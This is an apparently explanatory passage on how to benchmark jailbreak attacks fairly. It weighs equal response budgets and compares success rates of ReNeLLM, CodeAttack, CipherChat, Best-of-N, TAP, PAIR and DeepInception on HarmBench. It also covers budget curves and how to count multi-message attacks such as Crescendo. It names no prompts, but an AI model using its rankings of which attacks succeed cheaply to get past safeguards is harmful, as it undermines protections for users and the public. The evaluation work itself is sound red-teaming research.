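Some researchers object to giving every method the same budget. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), which reproduces published attacks, keeps each attack's original settings because a forced limit may make the method work differently than intended. Instead, it reports the average number of tokens each attack used alongside its ASR. The rewording attack on Vicuna gives this objection some support. Nguyen and colleagues cut its budget by reducing its five separate searches to one, and its inventors might fairly call the result a different attack.

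Equal budgets may also misrepresent real attackers. Someone who has downloaded an open model can query it without limit, but a user of a hosted service cannot.

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues for giving every attack the same limit on the number of responses from the target. Every attack needs these responses, testers can count them, and hosted services restrict them. The main alternative is to count the total computation used by the target, attacker and judge. But outsiders can't measure a closed model's computation, and two attacks with the same total may differ greatly in their risk of detection. The paper counts calls to the attacking model separately.

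The study tested 11 attacks on five models using HarmBench's 200 plain requests. The table shows the average share of goals that seven of the attacks achieved.

| Attack | How it produces prompts | Most responses per goal | Goals achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | A language model rewrites the request | 100 | 98.7% |
| CodeAttack | Eight hand-made templates | 8 | 90.7% |
| CipherChat | Five hand-made templates | 5 | 88.5% |
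| Best-of-N | Random changes to the text | 100 | 81.3% |
| TAP | A language model searches a tree of prompts | 100 | 70.3% |
| PAIR | A language model revises the prompt | 100 | 60.8% |
| DeepInception | Eight hand-made templates | 8 | 24.1% |

Two of the three sets of hand-made templates beat every automated attack except ReNeLLM, and they used far fewer responses. This supports counting a goal as achieved if any stored template achieves it, since averaging over the templates would have hidden much of their strength. But the attacking model had only seven billion parameters, and a stronger one might have helped the automated methods. The results also depend on a single judge, Llama Guard 4, without error rates measured against human labels for each attack, so it may have misjudged answers in unusual formats and inflated the templates' rates.

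Whole budget curves answer much of the objection, because they show each method at small and large budgets. On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP's attack success rate after five responses was 60.5 per cent, compared with 43.5 per cent for Best-of-N, but after 100 responses Best-of-N led by 96.0 to 91.5 per cent. Taking a small-budget result from such a curve can still be unfair to a method that would have searched differently if it had been set up for only five attempts. The tester can avoid this by choosing the best settings for each budget on the development goals and then running each version separately.

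The right measure of an attack's effort also depends on the attacker. The number of responses is a sensible limit for a hosted model, while money or computation makes more sense for a downloaded one. ReNeLLM needed 3.9 responses per goal on average but called its attacking model many times, so it may rank well by responses and poorly by money or computation. When the rankings differ, the tester should report one for each kind of attacker.

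Testers who set a shared limit on responses must still decide how to count attacks that take several messages. *Fair ASR* sends every prompt without the earlier conversation, which leaves out attacks such as Crescendo that build up to a request over many messages. Counting a ten-message conversation as one attempt favours the conversational attack, and counting it as ten favours single prompts, so the tester should report the results both ways.
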